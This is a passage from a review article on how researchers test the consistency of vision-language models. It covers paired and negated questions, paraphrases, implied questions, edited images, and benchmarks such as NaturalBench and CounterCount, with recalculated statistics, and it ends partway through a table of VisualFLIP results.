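With one variant per question, LXMERT answered 66% of the variants correctly and was consistent on 63.4% of the sets, meaning that it got both the original and the variant right. If its errors on the two were unrelated, the expected figure would be

0.839 × 0.66 ≈ 0.55,

or 55%. The observed figure is close to the maximum of 66%, so the errors cluster: when LXMERT got a variant right, it had nearly always got the original right too. Assuming that it scored 83.9% on this group of originals, it answered the variant correctly for about 76% of the originals it got right and only 16% of those it got wrong.

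A model that ignored the edited word in yes/no questions would show the reverse pattern, getting exactly one answer right in each pair. The clustering suggests that many of LXMERT's failures come from something both questions share, such as an object it can't recognise. Some of the clustering may also come from mixing easy templates with hard ones.

Consistency fell to 51.1% with up to three variants per question and 46.1% with up to five, while accuracy on the variants stayed at about 67%. Bitton and colleagues took the decline as a sign that success on one question doesn't carry over to its variants, but consistency will fall as sets grow for any model that makes errors, because a single error makes a whole set inconsistent. If errors were independent, consistency with five variants would be about 11% (0.839 × 0.67⁵). The comparison is rough because many sets had fewer than five variants,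 but 46.1% is far enough above 11% to show that LXMERT is more likely to get a question right when it gets others in the same set right.

The pattern is different when the edit changes which person a question is about. In *Examining Consistency of Visual Commonsense Reasoning based on Person Grounding*, Kim, Kang and Lee (2023) started from a dataset of questions about people's actions and intentions, each with four possible answers. Tags in the text, such as "Person 5", link each mention to someone in the image. One question is whether Person 5 will sit down on a chair, and the right answer is that she will sit soon if she doesn't dance. When Person 1 replaces Person 5 in the question, the options stay the same but the right answer becomes "No, she won't."

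The researchers wrote 159 such pairs, named VCR-CS, and had five people check each item. Six models from 2019 to 2022 scored 61–70% on the original questions and 39–43% on the edited ones, and got both right in only 20–25% of pairs. People scored about 92% on both versions and got both right in 87.8% of pairs. An earlier trial had hinted at the problem, because the models tested still scored over 40%, against 25% for guessing, when the researchers hid all the person tags in questions and answers.

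If errors on the two versions were unrelated, the six models would have answered both correctly in 26–29% of pairs. All six fell slightly below that, the reverse of LXMERT's result. With so few pairs, each shortfall could be chance, but we would expect it if models often gave the same answer to both versions, since the same option is never right for both people. Kim and colleagues also report how often both answers were right when a model's two answers differed. Dividing the share of all pairs with both answers right by this figure shows that five of the six models changed their answer in only 42–48% of pairs.

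### Left and right, same and different

Some edits reverse the answer without introducing a new word. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) describes the simplest, which swaps A and B in the question "Is A to the left or right of B?" The two versions differ only in word order, as with Hodosh and Hockenmaier's swapped captions. The same swap works for questions about whether one object is far or close compared with another.

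Recent VLMs handle the left–right version well. In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) tested ten open models on left–right and above–below questions about computer-drawn shapes and photographs of objects in controlled arrangements. Five models got every pair right on the drawings. On the photographs, LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 2023, got both questions right in 75.2% of pairs, compared with 89.2% for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B and 94.3% for InternVL3.5-14B.

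The remaining errors still look like a failure to register the swap. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 94.3% of the individual questions correctly. Because the pairs consist of these same questions, it must have got exactly one right in about 10.3% of pairs and neither right in about 0.5%. As with the Winograd pairs, getting exactly one right means giving both questions the same answer.

The same model can look far worse on a different task. Thube (2025), in *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, had models judge statements such as "The red car is left of the blue truck" as true or false, then swapped "left" and "right". LLaVA-1.5-7B changed its verdict in 1.2% of pairs and Qwen-VL-Chat, another older model, in 3.1%. The sample was small, but a model guessing at random would change its verdict half the time. The two models also accepted 78% and 75% of a separate set of plainly false statements,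 so they were evidently answering "true" to almost everything. LLaVA-1.5-7B did much better in the test by Song and colleagues. Although that test used different photographs, the result suggests that the model could often tell left from right and that its tendency to answer "true" hid this ability.

Pairs of opposite questions can separate a problem with the wording from a problem with vision. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) showed 15 VLMs classic optical illusions, along with altered and simplified versions. They asked opposite questions about each image, such as "Are the lines the same length?" and "Are the lines different in length?". If a model answers "yes" to one and "no" to the other, it has responded to the change of wording, whether or not it has judged the lines correctly.

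GPT-5 gave opposite answers in 92.3% of pairs, with both right in 61.2% and both wrong in 31.1%. In the other 7.7%, it gave the same answer twice and so got one question right. Its accuracy on individual questions was therefore about 65%, and most of its errors came from misjudging the image rather than mishandling "same" and "different". The Claude models tested gave opposite answers in 86–89% of pairs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, repeated its answer in 46.8%, for example by answering "no" to both questions. Sun and colleagues found no steady improvement above that size, with Qwen3-VL-8B giving opposite answers slightly more often than the 32-billion-parameter version.

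Models can have trouble with reversed words even when no image is involved. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) tests text-only language models on paired questions such as "Which city is larger?" and "Which city is smaller?" The models tended to be less accurate when asked for the smaller one, although the same facts answer both questions. When a VLM fails after such an edit, the weakness may come from its language model.

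### Adding "not"

Negation is a harder test for VLMs than exchanging two objects. In *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o negate questions from 20 existing datasets, so that "Who wrote this book?" became "Who did not write this book?". Each of the 7,379 questions has two options, the original right answer and a wrong one, and the negation reverses which is correct. Because both versions have two options, a random guess is equally likely to be right before and after the edit.

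The researchers tested 20 VLMs, which lost 29.7 points on average. Qwen2-VL-72B, the best of them, fell from 92.2% to 72.7%. Faulty questions explain little of this drop, since 97 of the 100 questions the researchers checked were sound. They also answered 100 questions themselves and scored 89%, with most of their errors on questions that needed specialist knowledge.

Larger models in some families did worse on the negated questions than smaller ones, before the largest recovered. The researchers' explanation is easy to put into numbers. Let a be a model's accuracy on the original questions, and s the share of negated questions in which it takes account of "not". When it overlooks "not", it picks the original right answer, which is now wrong. If the two abilities are independent, its accuracy on negated questions is

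s·a + (1 − s)(1 − a).

For a model that always overlooks "not", s is 0, so improving its accuracy on the original questions from 60% to 90% lowers its score on the negated ones from 40% to 10%. The score on negated questions recovers only once s rises. For Qwen2-VL-72B, the formula gives an s of about 77%, so the model seems to have overlooked the negation in nearly a quarter of cases. One possible reason is that training data contains few examples of negation. Zhang and colleagues found the word "not" in only 1.1% of the conversations used to train LLaVA.

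Some newer models are much smaller than earlier ones but not much more accurate on negated questions. In *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting*, Cai, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested several newer models on the NegVQA questions without special instructions. LLaVA-OneVision2-8B scored 73.2%, about the same as the far larger Qwen2-VL-72B, while Qwen3-VL-8B scored 70.6% and InternVL3-8B 65.1%. Cai and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions that express negation without "not", "no" or "without". On these, LLaVA-OneVision2-8B scored 60.6%, Qwen3-VL-8B 50.5% and InternVL3-8B 63.8%.

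Instructions in the prompt can help models answer negated questions. In one method, a program reduces each question to a pattern such as "Which X is not Y?", and the model studies a few examples and writes a one-sentence strategy for that pattern. Adding the pattern and the strategy to the prompt raised the average score of three 8-billion-parameter models on NegVQA from 69.6% to 77.0%.

However, this gain may not reflect a better grasp of negation. A pattern and strategy chosen at random still raised the average to 74.2%, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on matching them to the question. Some strategies amount to picking the wrong option. The one for counting begins, "Choose the option that represents the incorrect or less accurate number". Because every question in NegVQA is negated, a model can follow that advice without noticing "not". Mixing in the original questions would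 show whether the model had noticed it.

Cai and colleagues also instructed models to follow a fixed rule of removing the negation, answering the resulting question, and then choosing the other option. This helped the InternVL3 models but lowered Qwen3-VL-2B's score from 51.0% to 29.8%. With two options, a score that far below 50% means the model usually picked the answer to the question without "not". It apparently carried out the first two steps and left out the last.

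Measured progress on negation also depends on how researchers ask for the answer. In *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs*, Gu, Leong and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open VLMs on NegBench, a multiple-choice benchmark about negation. On its COCO photographs, InternVL-2.0-8B scored 48.8% and the later InternVL-3.0-8B scored 93.2%. The researchers then asked about each option separately, and a model got credit only if it accepted the correct option and rejected all the others. By this measure, the older model scored 45.6% and the newer one 54.1%.

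The stricter score is bound to be lower. With four options and independent errors, a model that made each yes/no judgement with 86% accuracy would get only about 54% of the questions entirely right. But that doesn't explain why one score rose by 44 points and the other by less than 9. Most of the improvement seems to be in comparing the options and picking the most plausible, which multiple choice allows. Gu and colleagues found that the models with weaker scores tended to accept more than one option.

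### Training on edited questions

If models fail because such edits are rare in their training data, adding them should help. Bitton and colleagues used their program to add 80,000 edited questions to GQA's 943,000 training questions. LXMERT's accuracy on the variants rose from 67.2% to 77.2%, and MAC's rose from 51.5% to 68.4%. On the original questions, LXMERT lost 1.3 points and MAC lost 0.5. The results were much the same when the researchers removed an equal number of original questions, so the larger training set does not explain the gains. But the same program generated the training and test variants, so the models may also have learned patterns specific to that program.

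Gains on the person swaps were smaller. Kim and colleagues trained a model named VILLA to recognise questions with the wrong person tag and to fill in missing tags. Its share of fully correct pairs rose from 20.4% to 25.7%, or about eight more pairs, while its accuracy on the ordinary questions fell from 74.8% to 74.0%. They suspected the original model got some of its accuracy from misleading patterns, such as words shared by a question and its right answer.

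The choice of reward also matters. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency*, trained VLMs on pairs that differ by a known change, such as a negated question, reordered options or a mirrored image. A rule derives the second correct answer from the first, and the model earns a bonus when its two answers are consistent with each other and both correct. This training raised the share of fully correct pairs from 24.1% to 45.7%, compared with 28.8% for training on the original questions alone. Training on pairs that changed only the text reached 35.6%, so much of the benefit came from combining text changes with image changes.

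In one variation, Liu and colleagues gave the bonus whenever the two answers were logically compatible, even if both were wrong. The answers were then compatible in 81.1% of pairs, compared with 75.9% under the main method, but both were correct in only 38.4%. In another 42.7%, both were wrong but compatible, up from 37.3% before any training.

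## Rewording questions and asking logically linked ones

Two questions about an image can be logically linked even when their answers differ. A model that answers "red" to "What colour is the cup?" should answer "yes" to "Is the cup red?". A researcher can check this without knowing the cup's real colour, but a model can pass with two wrong answers.

### Paraphrases

A paraphrase changes a question's wording but not its meaning. Jimenez, Russakovsky and Narasimhan (2022), in *CARETS*, paired "What color is the bottle on the shelf, white or blue?" with "Does the color of the bottle on the shelf seem more white or blue?". They generated such pairs automatically from templates, using GQA's scene graphs to fill in the objects. *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2019) had instead used three human rephrasings for each of 40,000 questions.

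On the rephrased questions in CARETS, LXMERT answered 67.8% of individual questions correctly. It gave the same answer to both versions in 83.8% of pairs, compared with 96.6% for people. Both of LXMERT's answers were right in only 61.9% of pairs, so it gave the same wrong answer twice (about 22% of pairs) more often than it changed its answer (16%).

LXMERT was less consistent when the options in a question changed order. When "a van or a truck" became "a truck or a van", for example, the two answers should match, but across such pairs LXMERT's answers differed 29% of the time and people's about 1%. LXMERT may have misinterpreted some of these questions, since it sometimes gave an answer other than "yes" or "no" when asked whether an image contained one object or another.

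Jimenez and colleagues then added 95,000 template questions to LXMERT's training data. The model answered both questions correctly in 81.5% of rephrased pairs, up from 61.9%, and its accuracy on GQA barely changed. As in the experiment by Bitton and colleagues, the same program generated the training and test questions, so the gain may not extend to questions rephrased by people.

### Details nobody needed

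According to the philosopher Paul Grice, people in conversation follow maxims, such as giving neither too much nor too little information. "What colour is the cup on the plate?" breaks this maxim when the picture has only one cup, because "on the plate" is unnecessary. Listeners can usually cope when a speaker breaks a maxim. Shah, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering*, tested whether VLMs can too.

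Researchers took 1,000 questions from VQA v2 and had three VLMs from 2024 add details about appearance, such as the shape of a dessert, or about position, such as where a woman is standing. Online workers answered the new questions, and the researchers kept those whose answers matched the original ones. Each VLM then answered the questions it had modified and those the other two had modified.

On yes/no and counting questions, accuracy fell by about 6% on average across the 18 combinations of model, question writer and kind of detail, with results ranging from a 0.3% gain to a 13.1% loss. Details from Gemini-1.5-Flash lowered accuracy the most, and those from Claude-3.5-Sonnet the least. The cause is unclear, but Gemini may have added more detail, or more details that didn't quite match the picture, which people could overlook more easily than a model could. Answers also changed more often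 than the drop in accuracy suggests, since some changes from wrong to right will have cancelled out changes from right to wrong.

### New questions about the same image

The benchmark by Singla and colleagues varies the question much more. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions for each of the benchmark's 540 images. Its input always included the image, and for three of the questions it also included other material, such as the original question or simpler questions about what the image shows. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of three of the eleven models. Claude rated how similar each new question was to the original, with 5 as the most similar.

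| Material besides the image | Similarity to original | Answers that reviewers corrected | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3.5-9B | Phi-4 Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (original question) | – | – | 74.3 | 69.3 | 49.8 |
| Original question and simpler questions from a chat | 3.16 | 11.9% | 58.5 | 58.7 | 29.1 |
| Simpler questions written in one step | 2.83 | 11.7% | 53.3 | 56.8 | 22.6 |
| Original question and answer | 1.86 | 21.9% | 46.1 | 45.7 | 19.1 |
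| None | 1.31 | 42.8% | 35.9 | 42.0 | 10.0 |

All eleven models did worst on the questions Gemini wrote from the image alone. These questions ask for different things than the originals, and Claude also rated them as harder. Human reviewers corrected 42.8% of Gemini's answers to the hardest set, which suggests many of those questions were difficult or ambiguous.

The original wording may also have revealed some answers, but this is unlikely to be the main cause of the drop because the small open models scored low without images. One of them, Phi-4 Multimodal, lost 40 points between the original and the hardest questions. Questions it could answer from the text alone explain at most about nine of those points.

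### When one answer implies another

With entailment, an answer to one question fixes the answer to another. Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh (2019), in *Are Red Roses Red?*, give the example of a model that correctly counted one bird in a picture. It then answered "no" when asked whether there were any birds and "yes" when asked whether there were two. The researchers wrote a program that turns a question and its correct answer into new yes/no questions. From "What room is this?" and "bathroom", it can produce three kinds:

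- an equivalent question, "Is this a bathroom?" (yes)
- a necessary condition, "Is there a bathroom in the picture?" (yes)
- an excluded alternative, "Is this a kitchen?" (no)

People were shown the original question and answer without the image, to test whether that answer settles the implied question. They were willing to answer 99% of the implied questions, and 97% of those answers were right. They attempted only 13% of other questions about the same images.

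The researchers tested three models on questions whose answers followed from ones the models had already answered correctly. Their average consistency was 72.5–75.0%. They got 87–92% of the necessary conditions right but only 42–50% of the excluded alternatives. In the examples, necessary conditions call for "yes" and excluded alternatives for "no", so a bias toward "yes" could explain much of the gap. The models did worst, at 22–35%, when the question named a number one higher than the correct count. Numbers appear in 12.3% of the dataset's answers but only 0.3% of its questions, so the models were trained on few questions containing numbers.

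Adding implied questions to the training data raised consistency to 94–95% on questions the program generated. On implications that people wrote, consistency rose only from 72–74% to 76–78%, because the models had mostly learned the program's patterns.

Some implications also require common sense. *Sunny and Dark Outside?!* (Ray, Sikka and colleagues, 2019) introduced ConVQA, a dataset in which, for example, a "yes" to whether a pizza is vegetarian implies a "no" to whether it has pepperoni. A strong model of the time answered 60.03% of the common-sense questions correctly, but got every question right in only 26.13% of the sets of related questions. Most of that low score reflects ordinary errors rather than inconsistency. With about 3.5 questions per set, a model with the same accuracy and unrelated errors would get only about 17% of sets entirely right.

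### The perception behind a reasoning question

A model may also be right for the wrong reason. *SQuINTing at VQA Models* (Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that correctly answered "yes" to "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?" but wrongly answered "green" when asked whether the bananas were mostly green or yellow. The researchers had workers write 238,000 such sub-questions about what a person would need to see to answer a reasoning question. They then tested Pythia, a leading model from 2018.

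Pythia got the sub-question wrong in 28.27% of the pairs where it answered the reasoning question correctly and in 42% of the pairs where it didn't, so its accuracy on the two questions was only weakly related. It answered the reasoning question correctly in 74% of the pairs where it got the sub-question right and in 61% of the pairs where it got the sub-question wrong.

If Pythia judged ripeness from colour, a mistake about colour should usually have led to a wrong answer about ripeness. But many of the reasoning questions are easy to guess. People who saw neither the image nor the sub-questions got 52% of them right, so Pythia could have reached 61% with little relevant perception. Selvaraju and colleagues also point out that a model might judge ripeness from black spots, or detect the colour correctly but fail to connect it with the word "yellow".

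The opposite failure is easier to interpret. In 17.4% of all pairs, Pythia got the sub-question right and the reasoning question wrong. People given the sub-questions and their answers but no image answered 89.3% of the reasoning questions correctly, so the information was usually sufficient. However, they had all the sub-questions for an image, whereas each pair contains only one.

The researchers then trained Pythia to use the same image regions for a reasoning question and its sub-questions. Among reasoning questions it answered correctly, the share of sub-questions it also got right rose from 71.7% to 76.8%. On a version of the data designed to stop models from exploiting common answers, that share rose only from 75.7% to 75.8%. Much of the apparent gain may therefore have come from learning which answers were common.

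### Contradictions in current models

In *Seeking in Space*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested current models on linked questions about real rooms. A model moves through photographs of a room for up to 40 steps and then answers several questions at once. Some groups of questions ask for two distances and a comparison between them. Others ask where an object is from two opposite viewpoints. If a lamp is on the left for someone at the sofa facing the door, it is on the right for someone at the door facing the sofa.

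The six proprietary models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, contradicted their own distance estimates in at most 2.9% of cases but gave incompatible answers to 10–37% of the pairs with opposite viewpoints. There were only 53 of these pairs, and the rates leave out any pair in which a model declined to answer.

Liu and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is a symptom of error, noting that the models never contradicted themselves when all their answers in a group were correct. For the opposite viewpoints, this is true by definition, because two correct answers are always consistent. A second test provides better evidence. When the researchers gave the models photographs from a route that showed everything the questions required, Claude Opus 5.5's contradictions about viewpoints fell from 15.1% to 3.8%, and GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from 18.4% to 1.9%. Many of their contradictions evidently came from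 missing or forgotten evidence rather than from a separate problem with logic.

Some small open models contradicted themselves in more than 90% of these pairs, compared with the 75% expected from random answers. A model that gives the same answer from both viewpoints always contradicts itself, so these models may often have ignored the change of viewpoint.

Opus 5.5 also seems to have made many errors that the consistency check missed. When it explored on its own, it answered 72% of the viewpoint questions correctly, so 100 pairs would contain about 56 wrong answers. The roughly 15 contradictory pairs can account for at most 30 of these, which leaves at least 26 in about 13 pairs where both answers were wrong but compatible. This estimate assumes that the linked questions were about as hard as the other viewpoint questions.

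### How much agreement is enough

Researchers often treat a stable answer as a reliable one. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, worked out when this is justified. They redrew charts in eight styles without changing the data, so the correct answer stayed the same, as it does when a question is reworded. Let p be the probability that a model gives the correct answer across styles, and β the probability of its most common wrong answer. Errors are spread out to degree L if

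β ≤ (1 − p) / L.

A wrong answer's share then cannot exceed 1/L. If the errors divide evenly among three wrong answers, L is 3, and any answer with more than a third of the total must be correct. Many of the linked questions above are yes/no questions, which have only one wrong answer, so L is 1 and even complete agreement does not guarantee that the answer is correct.

For the charts where a model's most common answer was wrong, the median L was 1.33–1.50 across three small open models. At these values, agreement must exceed 67–75% to guarantee a correct answer. Those thresholds apply to a model's true probabilities, which eight answers estimate only roughly. A researcher also needs some data with known answers to measure L.

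Training a model to agree with itself can make it less accurate. When the researchers trained a model on its own most common answers, its accuracy fell in all five runs. Their explanation is that such training concentrates a model's errors on one wrong answer, which makes agreement less informative.

### A blind spot that can be computed

In a companion paper, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, worked out exactly which errors a consistency check will miss. Suppose the correct answer is a, but the model misreads the chart in a systematic way and answers e(a). The researcher then edits the chart's data so that the correct answer becomes φ(a). Without knowing a, the researcher can still apply φ to the model's first answer and compare the result with its second. The check misses the error when

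e(φ(a)) = φ(e(a)).

The error and the edit commute, meaning they give the same result in either order. When an edit preserves the answer, φ(a) = a, so both orders give e(a). Every systematic misreading therefore passes the test, and more rewordings or chart styles of the same kind won't reveal it.

Edits that change the answer can expose some of these errors. Suppose a bar's value is 40, but the model reads every value as 10 too high and answers 50. If the researcher doubles the data, the model should answer 100 to be consistent with its first answer, but it answers 90. Doubling doesn't expose a model that reads every value as 50% too high, because it answers 60 and then 120, which is double 60. Adding 10 to the data exposes this error, because the model then answers 75 instead of 70.

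Together, multiplying and adding expose every error of the form e(a) = αa + β, where β is now a fixed offset. If the edit multiplies the data by c, the mismatch is β(1 − c), which is zero only if β is zero. If the edit adds δ, the mismatch is δ(α − 1), which is zero only if α is 1. In practice, the researchers allowed a 5% mismatch, so small errors could still go undetected.

They tested the idea on 900 charts with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In 97 cases, the model was wrong even though at least 75% of its answers across the eight styles agreed. Checks based on edited data flagged 53.6% of these errors, but also 14% of correct answers. In a smaller test, a method that combined rewording with restyling flagged none of the ten such errors. Overall, agreement still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When a right answer and a wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had higher agreement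 about 79% of the time. Combining both kinds of check raised this to 91%.

Confused labels are harder to detect. If a model always mistakes A for B and B for A, swapping the two labels produces exactly the change that its first answer predicts. On 150 charts with six categories, swapping two labels exposed 5.3% of label errors, and moving every label along by one exposed 44.0%. The researchers treat this eightfold improvement as a match for their theory, but the theory predicts an eightfold difference in missed errors. Under their theory, a swap misses 48 of the 720 possible rearrangements of six labels, and moving every label misses 6. If all rearrangements were equally likely, both edits would expose over 90% of errors, so the result supports moving every label but not the predicted ratio.

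The same problem can occur with the cup and the plate. Suppose a model attaches each colour to the wrong object and calls the red cup blue. If a researcher swaps the colours in the image, the model will call the cup red, which is the change its first answer predicts. The check misses the mistake, but anyone who knows the cup's real colour would notice it from the first answer.

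## Changing the image while keeping the question

Researchers can ask a model "What colour is the cup?" about a picture of a red cup, and then about the same picture with a blue cup. Any hint in the wording is the same both times, so a model that relied on the question alone would give the same answer twice and could not get both right.

Image pairs can fail to detect that a model ignores the question. A model that always reports the colour of the largest object will pass this test if the cup is the largest object in both pictures. A picture can also lead a model to answer from what it expects instead of what the picture shows, as Ding and colleagues found with animals that had the wrong number of legs. Researchers therefore combine image pairs with question pairs, or choose images that contradict what a model would expect.

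### Removing objects from photographs

The builders of VQA v2 searched for a second photograph with a different answer. Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019), in *Towards Causal VQA*, edited the photographs in that dataset instead. Their program erased objects and used a neural network to fill the gaps with plausible background. It made two kinds of edit:

- For an answer-preserving edit, it removed something that neither the question nor the answer mentioned, such as a person when the question was about the colour of a surfboard.
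- For an answer-changing edit, it removed one of the objects in a counting question, so the correct answer fell by one.

A list of synonyms stopped the program from removing a person when the question mentioned a "biker". The program also left an object alone if it filled 10% or more of the image or overlapped a lot with something the question mentioned.

The researchers tested three classifiers of the time: a simple network, one that gave more weight to some image regions than others (SAAA), and one that broke each question into steps (SNMN). After they removed an irrelevant object from the image, the simple network changed 17.9% of its answers, SAAA 7.9% and SNMN 6.5%. SNMN changed fewer answers than SAAA even though it was less accurate on the original photographs, at 66.0% against 70.3%.

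Some of the changed answers went from wrong to right. In one photograph, removing a pink umbrella led the models to name the colour of a balloon correctly. Such corrections made up 6.9% of the simple network's answers. Agarwal and colleagues argue that if the edits only disturbed the model at random, the rate would be about 0.013%, because a random switch among 3,000 possible answers would seldom land on the right one.

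The corrections are poor evidence that the models had been using the object that disappeared. When a slight disturbance changes a model's answer, the model usually switches to its second-ranked answer out of the 3,000 available. On a yes/no question, that answer is normally right whenever the first is wrong.

On the counting questions, the models failed to lower their answer by exactly one in 78–81% of cases. That figure includes many photographs the models had already miscounted. The published breakdown implies that a model got the edited version wrong at least 59% of the time when it had counted the original correctly.

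Training on the edited photographs reduced the share of inconsistent counts from 77–84% to 52–60%, while accuracy on the original photographs stayed about the same. Training on irrelevant removals had much less effect. The simple network, for example, changed 16.1% of its answers after this training, down from 17.2%.

### Two questions crossed with two images

*NaturalBench* (2024) combines image pairs with question pairs. Each item has two images and two questions, arranged so that the answers alternate. With cups and plates, an item could look like this:

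| | Is the cup red? | Is the plate red? |
|---|---|---|
| Red cup on a blue plate | yes | no |
| Blue cup on a red plate | no | yes |

The benchmark reports three scores besides plain accuracy:

- *Question accuracy* is the share of questions that a model answers correctly for both images, which means getting a whole column right.
- *Image accuracy* is the share of images for which it answers both questions correctly, which means getting a whole row right.
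- *Group accuracy* is the share of items for which all four answers are correct.

A model that guesses "yes" or "no" at random gets half of the answers right. It gets a given row or column right with probability ½ × ½, or 25%, and all four answers right with probability (½)⁴, or 6.25%. A model that always answers "yes" also has a plain accuracy of 50%, but it gets exactly one answer right in every row and column, so it scores zero on all three paired measures.

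The paired scores also reveal subtler failures. A model that ignores the image answers a question the same way for every image, and scores zero on question accuracy. A model that ignores the question gives the same answer to every question about an image, and scores zero on image accuracy.

The images are unedited photographs. The researchers paired photographs when CLIP, a model that matches images with text, had mixed up their captions. ChatGPT then used the captions to write questions with a different answer for each photograph, and the researchers kept a question only if two people agreed on its answers. This produced 7,600 combinations of image and question in English. Choosing pairs this way makes the benchmark harder than it would be with random photographs. It may be especially hard for the many VLMs that use CLIP as their vision encoder, because they get their image information from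 a model that tends to confuse these pairs.

The researchers tested 55 VLMs, and the table gives some of their scores in percent. The last column is the fourth power of plain accuracy, which is what group accuracy would be if a model's errors were unrelated.

| | Plain accuracy | Question accuracy | Image accuracy | Group accuracy | Group accuracy if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
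| People | 97.5 | 94.6 | 95.0 | 92.1 | 90.4 |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 67.5 | 68.8 | 47.3 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 64.4 | 66.4 | 39.6 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 79.9 | 61.3 | 64.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.3 | 37.7 | 43.8 | 12.7 | 20.5 |
| BLIP-2 (smaller version) | 56.2 | 14.0 | 17.1 | 2.1 | 10.0 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

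o3 had the highest group accuracy of the 55 models, but it was still 37 points behind people. Much of that gap comes from the strictness of the measure, since a model with 86.1% accuracy and unrelated errors would score almost exactly what o3 did. The older models scored lower than their accuracy would predict. BLIP-2 answered more individual questions correctly than a coin toss would, but got fewer whole groups right.

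This is because these models often gave the same answer for both images, which is right for exactly one of them. This happened on about 59% of questions for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 34% for GPT-4o, 25% for o3 and 6% for people. Each share is twice the difference between plain accuracy and question accuracy.

Repeating an answer doesn't necessarily mean that the change of image had no effect. A model may raise its probability for "yes" when the cup is red, but favour "yes" so strongly that it gives that answer for the blue cup too. To test for this, the researchers had models choose answer a₀ over answer a₁ only when

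P(a₀ | q, i) − P(a₁ | q, i) > τ,

where q is the question, i is the image and τ is a threshold. The usual threshold is zero. For each question, the researchers moved it to a level at which the model gave different answers to the two images. GPT-4o's question accuracy then rose from 65.0% to 94.0%, and that of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 rose from 38.6% to 86.2%.

Guessing would score 50% under this rule, because there are only two ways to assign two different answers to two images. Both models scored well above that, so the image usually moved their probabilities in the right direction even when their answers stayed the same. But the adjustment relies on knowing that the two answers differ, and that information isn't available when a model receives a single image. The higher scores measure what the models detected, and nobody could obtain them in ordinary use.

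*Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for some newer open models on a subset of 585 groups. Qwen3-VL-8B had a group accuracy of 30.3% and a plain accuracy of 77.7%, while InternVL3.5-8B had 31.1% and 76.6%. Ordinary training on other pairs from the benchmark raised Qwen3-VL-8B's group accuracy to 38.9%. Also rewarding the model for giving each answer a higher probability on its own image than on the other raised it only slightly more, to 39.8%. None of these scores covers the frontier models of 2026.

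### Pictures with an unusual count

Most photographs in NaturalBench show ordinary scenes, so a model's prior will often match the image. Alzahrani and colleagues designed CounterCount so that the two conflict. The average accuracy of 16 VLMs fell from 91.6% on CounterCount's ordinary images to 49.5% on its altered ones, while people scored 97.5% on the altered images. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Sonnet 5, and 14 open models from the Qwen3-VL, Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6, Qwen3.8, Gemma-3 and Gemma-4 families.

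An image generator made each of the 554 pairs by drawing an ordinary picture and then changing one count in it, for example by giving a cat three tails. The researchers checked every pair by hand and had the generator try again if the result was unclear. In the main test, models chose from four options without reasoning first. When models had to complete a sentence with a number instead, they scored 90.9% on ordinary images and 46.8% on altered ones, so the options don't explain the drop.

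The scores for people are based on the most common answer among twenty-five people, who answered a question about each image after seeing it for a few seconds. A single person would probably score somewhat lower than 97.5%.

The models gave the usual count more often when an animal or object had fewer parts than usual (64–67% of images) than when it had extra parts (22–36%). One possible reason is that a leg or a wheel is often hidden in ordinary photographs. A model that learned from such photographs could do well by answering "four" for a dog with three visible legs, although the altered images in CounterCount are meant to make clear that the part is missing, not hidden.

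Some of the errors also come from ordinary difficulty with counting. Accuracy on the altered images fell from 69% when the correct count was two to 20% when it was seven or more. It varied by subject too, from 20% for insects and other bugs to 82% for houses and similar buildings. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family, except in Gemma-3.

If models give the usual count because they recognise the animal, hiding its identity should improve their accuracy. The researchers blurred everything in the altered images except the parts to be counted. Average accuracy rose by 4.3 points, and the share of answers that gave the usual count fell by 4.8 points. This is a weak test, since the shape of a leg or a feather can still reveal that the animal is a bird.

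A warning in the prompt had a similar effect. The models' average accuracy rose to 53.8% when they were told that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw. People scored 97.8% with the same warning, almost the same as without it.

The researchers also let the 4B and 27B versions of Qwen3.5 and the E2B and 31B versions of Gemma-4 reason at length before answering. Their accuracy on altered images rose by 3.8 points on average. In a further test on the 14 open models, they increased the weight that parts of each network gave to the altered region. This added only 3.3 points, even though they tried 12 settings and kept the best one for each model.

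All four changes shifted answers away from the usual count, which supports the idea that a prior influenced the answers. But accuracy was 42 points lower on altered images than on ordinary ones, and none of the changes recovered more than about a tenth of that drop. The models may fall back on the usual count even when warned and given time to reason, or they may misperceive the unusual part. Accuracy scores alone can't separate these explanations.

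### Puzzles with no familiar answer

A model may also repeat an answer when it has no general knowledge to rely on. *VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 687 pairs of images, most of them diagrams and puzzles. In one pair, turning a mirror sends a laser beam to a different endpoint. In another, the label on a weight changes from 8 kg to 4 kg. A computer program drew 515 of the pairs, and the other 172 were made by editing images from an existing set of mathematics problems.

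Besides the share of pairs with both answers right, the researchers report a *collapse rate*:

collapse rate = (pairs with at least one right answer and the same answer twice) / (pairs with at least one right answer).

The measure leaves out pairs with no right answer because a model couldn't solve them. The table shows results, in percent, for nine of the 24 models tested.

| Model | Both answers right | Collapse rate |
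|---|---|---|
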